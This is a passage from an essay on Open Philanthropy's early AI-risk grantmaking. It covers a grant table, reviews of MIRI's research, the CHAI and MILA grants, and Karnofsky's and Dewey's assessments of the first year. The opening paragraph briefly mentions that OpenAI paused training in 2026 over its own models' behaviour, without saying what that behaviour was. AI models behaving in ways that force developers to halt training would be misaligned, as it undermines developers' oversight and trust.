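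The laws have not visibly slowed the industry either. The leading American companies stayed in California and kept releasing stronger models, and when OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, the reason was its own models' behaviour. Some of Europe's other AI rules, such as those for systems used in hiring, could still prove clumsy, but they address ordinary harms and do not depend on the arguments that Open Philanthropy funded.

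The staff guessed in 2015 that bad regulation was not the most likely result, and that has held up so far. It is harder to say how much their grants contributed. Some grantees helped write the reporting rules in Biden's order, which supports the claim that thoughtful attention can produce sensible policy. Others promoted the licensing plans that came closest to what the staff had warned against. Opponents, a governor's veto and a divided Congress did at least as much to prevent premature regulation as the funder's caution.

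## What the first year of giving showed

In May 2016 Karnofsky promised to review Open Philanthropy's progress on AI risk in about a year and to reconsider how its senior staff spent their time. By the middle of 2017, the organization had chosen about a dozen grants for the cause besides the $30 million for OpenAI. These grants totaled about $14 million and followed his published plan more closely than the OpenAI grant did.

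### Where the money went

The amounts and dates in the table come from the funders' pages on each grant. For the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Future of Humanity Institute grants, the date is when Open Philanthropy published its explanation.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson, George Mason University | June 2016 | $277,435 over three years | Analysing how AI might develop |
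| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Starting an academic centre for AI safety |
| MIRI | August 2016 | $500,000 for one year | General support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | December 2016 | $199,000 | Early work on policy questions |
| AI Impacts | December 2016 | $32,000 | Research on strategy |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | Reserves and new staff |
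| Percy Liang, Stanford | March 2017 | $25,000 | Time to plan a larger project |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | May 2017 | $2,400,000 over four years | Technical safety research |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | May 2017 | $1,337,600 over four years | Technical safety research |
| UCLA School of Law | May 2017 | $1,536,222 | Fellowship, research and meetings on AI governance |
| Future of Life Institute | May 2017 | $100,000 | Running a new call for technical proposals |
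| Allan Dafoe, Yale | July 2017 | $299,320 | Research on the global politics of AI |

In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky put the 2016 AI grants at about $11 million. The grants to Berkeley, Montreal, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and AI Impacts, together with Hanson's original award of $264,525, add up to $10.95 million. Karnofsky included Montreal even though Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* gives the award date as May 2017. He counted a grant once a staff member had recommended it and he and Tuna had approved it, and months could pass before Open Philanthropy completed the paperwork and announced it.

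His plan had named four main kinds of grant: "shovel-ready" grants to existing groups, technical research, analysis of strategy and policy, and training. Technical research grants to Berkeley and Montreal made up 73% of the 2016 money. Shovel-ready grants to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute made up 23%, and three small grants for analysis made up less than 5%. If the whole Future of Humanity Institute grant counts as analysis, the share for analysis rises to 23%. No money went to a separate training programme that year.

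### A new centre at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its grant on 29 August. Stuart Russell led the centre, with seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. The centre's possible research topics included how a machine could learn people's values from text and video, and how to give it a goal that contains a vague word such as "health".

Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on the risks. It hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a recognised part of machine learning and make it easier for researchers to take up the subject. Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, but some of it was spread over ten years and most was already committed. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of no other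 funder likely to provide it soon. Without the grant, the centre probably would not have opened when it did.

Staff also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The spending condition is a useful test because the grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, so the centre could hardly spend $2 million without attracting other donors. The reputation condition is weaker because a single friendly adviser could satisfy it.

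In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with nearly $12 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. That more than doubled the annual amount. The renewal shows that the funder was still satisfied, but the funder was judging its own choice.

### A grant despite strong reservations

MIRI was harder to judge because it worked outside mainstream academia on unusual mathematical questions, and few people were clearly qualified to assess the results. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four were papers, and two of the project's technical advisers read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed the papers. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and then staff and advisers discussed it for a day.

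Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper impressed its outside reviewer. Staff compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Dewey later said this scenario mattered most to the project's grantmaking.

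MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time to discuss the work. This may be right, but if so, staff could not learn much about MIRI's progress from the review.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000 for one year. Some of its reasons for making the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention, and its senior staff had put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI might attract technical people to the field who would not otherwise work at a leading laboratory. It saw a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year and chose the one it thought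 would best signal its attitude. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest to date and hoped that the grant and other donations would help double its research team again.

Despite these reservations, Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017, giving it $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had earlier declined to give. The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The review came from an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. Staff also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI's approach, since they had by then supported several other groups.

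One enthusiastic reader seems to have outweighed a dozen mostly lukewarm ones. There was some reason for this, because the outside reviewers in 2016 had not seen the logical induction result, which MIRI wanted kept confidential at the time. Staff were still sceptical, given the balance of their advisers' opinions, and claimed only that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That is consistent with hits-based giving, but few unusual projects would fail to meet that standard.

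### Paying established professors

The Montreal grant went mainly to Yoshua Bengio, whose laboratory was among the best in deep learning. Many of the most talented researchers spent time there before moving to other universities or to companies, so Open Philanthropy (2017) hoped the grant would reach people well beyond the institute. Bengio said he could use $400,000 a year for safety research. Two colleagues at McGill University, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, estimated they could use $200,000 a year. Open Philanthropy funded both amounts in full for four years.

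The laboratory was already fairly well funded, so the grant mattered mostly for what its students might choose to study. It probably did not change Bengio's own views, since Open Philanthropy reported that he already shared much of its outlook when they discussed the grant. In a LessWrong discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been dismissive of the subject three years earlier and credited a Future of Life Institute conference with changing his mind, though this is only one person's impression.

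Percy Liang's grants at Stanford show how much staff time such projects took. Open Philanthropy first gave him $25,000 so he could spend time on its investigation. He then submitted a research proposal, which two technical advisers reviewed. Open Philanthropy planned to check on his progress about every six months. Liang would spend about a fifth of his research time on the project, alongside about three graduate students. The research grant was worth about $330,000 a year, several times what many winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme received.

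Staff and advisers disagreed with both Bengio and Liang about which problems were most promising, and Dewey had once doubted a line of research until Liang persuaded him it was likely to be useful. These disagreements are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that the professors were not just telling a funder what it wanted to hear. They also show how little agreement there was about which research would reduce the risks.

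### Policy and training came later

Hanson planned to study a future in which AI develops through the steady accumulation of ordinary software and no single group controls it. Open Philanthropy did not necessarily consider this the most likely future, but wanted more scenarios analysed. It was fairly confident that nobody else planned to fund the work, and believed Hanson would otherwise turn to other research. Hanson would soon question the value of early work on AI risk, but this project described one possible future and did not assess the case for making AI risk a priority.

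Two of the other grants for analysis were small. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, received support for preliminary policy work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016). Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $32,000 and later another $100,000 over two years.

Most of the money that could count as strategy funding went to the Future of Humanity Institute, which planned to put £1 million of its £1.62 million into reserves. With a little over a year's spending in reserve, it could offer people jobs before it knew whether its next grant application had succeeded. Open Philanthropy (2017) admired Bostrom's work but worried that much of the institute's most influential output came from him, and his research was already funded. It also thought that junior researchers had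 little guidance and that the institute had limited experience of policy analysis. Its staff suspected that extra money might bring sharply diminishing returns.

The grants to UCLA and Dafoe in 2017 added $1.8 million for policy and governance. Open Philanthropy expected Dafoe to hire two full-time research assistants and do part of the work at Oxford. Training took longest, and it was May 2018 before Open Philanthropy made the first awards under the fellowship Dewey had planned. It chose seven PhD students from more than 180 applicants and expected to spend about $1.2 million on them over five years. The number of applicants suggests that plenty of students were interested by then, though it does not show how many had the skills or judgement the project wanted.

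### Karnofsky's review

The promised review of AI was four short paragraphs in Karnofsky's longer post about all of Open Philanthropy's work. Open Philanthropy recommended more than $100 million in grants in 2016, up from less than $20 million in 2015. These totals leave out $50 million that it advised Good Ventures to give to GiveWell's top charities. AI received roughly a tenth of the 2016 total, the least of the four main causes.

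| Cause | Target for 2016 | Recommended in 2016 | Early results Karnofsky reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | At least $10 million | A little over $21 million | None yet |
| Criminal justice reform | At least $10 million | About $20 million | A law in Illinois that a grantee expected to reduce the prison population by about 3,000 |
| Farm animal welfare | At least $10 million | About $15 million | Company pledges that would benefit more than 250 million hens a year |
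| AI risk | None | About $11 million | None yet |

That September, the article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* presented the Berkeley grant as a sign that AI had moved near the top of the funder's priorities. AI had become a top priority, but the amount of money granted was a poor measure of that. A $16 million biosecurity grant to the Center for Health Security was nearly three times as large as the Berkeley grant and could go to an existing organisation that staff already knew. The AI grants took much more work per dollar, as Karnofsky had expected.

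Besides making grants, staff had published their views, met people in the relevant fields and developed a process for funding technical research. Karnofsky felt much better informed than a year earlier and had a clearer idea of what to do next, but he did not think he could point to any tangible impact. That counts only slightly against the cause, since biosecurity had none either and most of the grants were less than a year old. Some of the results in the other two causes were also still promises, since companies' pledges would help hens only once they were carried out.

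Karnofsky decided to keep Dewey on AI full-time and to continue spending part of his own, Beckstead's, and Helen Toner's time on it. He wrote that the work had not required Open Philanthropy to cut or suspend any other top-priority work, but the cross-cutting work he had expected AI to displace was not a top priority. Open Philanthropy did fall short on that work. It had not published its summary of the history of philanthropy, and it spent less time than expected on improving writeups and cost-effectiveness estimates. It had also failed to finish separating from GiveWell, a delay he attributed to the unexpected complexity of the separation, not to AI.

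Karnofsky had planned to reconsider how much senior staff time to spend on the cause, but in May 2016 he had not named any result that would lead him to reduce it. Open Philanthropy had been stricter with some of its grantees. For instance, it told Bengio's institute that it would probably not renew the grant if Bengio spent half or more of the money on research it did not find promising. Karnofsky also put off a serious assessment of past grants for a year or two, because he expected most of them to take several years to have a noticeable effect. This was reasonable, but it meant the decision to continue depended mostly on what the staff had learned and how promising the cause still seemed to them.

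### Dewey's verdict on the three criteria

In a 2017 talk, Dewey revisited the case Karnofsky had made a year earlier. On importance, he still thought there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He named the year so that the forecast would not move back every time someone repeated it. One year could hardly have tested the estimate, because if the 10% were spread evenly over 20 years, a year without transformative AI would lower the remaining chance only to about 9.5%. His main evidence was still conversations with researchers.

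He thought the cause was still highly neglected, since few other funders had joined even though growing public interest in AI could easily have attracted more. But neglect depends on total spending, which Open Philanthropy had itself increased. Its OpenAI grant was $10 million a year, about as much as Farquhar had expected the whole field to spend in 2017, although OpenAI did not have to use the money for safety. The joint safety research by OpenAI and DeepMind was also a small sign that companies might do some of the work without philanthropic funding.

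The year had produced more new evidence about tractability than about the other criteria. Dewey thought tractability was probably towards the high end of the range the staff had expected. He had found it easier than expected to talk to AI researchers and to find projects that both they and the staff thought worthwhile. He was also pleased by how quickly the academics took up the problems at the project's trial workshop for grantees and potential grantees. He was not as confident about strategy.

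The first year of giving is good evidence that money and patient conversation could interest strong researchers in safety, which Karnofsky had only hoped for in 2016. It is weaker evidence that their research would make a catastrophe less likely. Researchers also have a reason to find common ground with a potential funder.

Both assessments came from people who had committed their own time to the work. Open Philanthropy had done better with its $500,000 grant to MIRI. It had commissioned outside reviews, published several of them anonymously, and explained its doubts at length. It did not commission an outside review of its decision to make AI risk a priority, which by mid-2017 had led it to commit more than $40 million.
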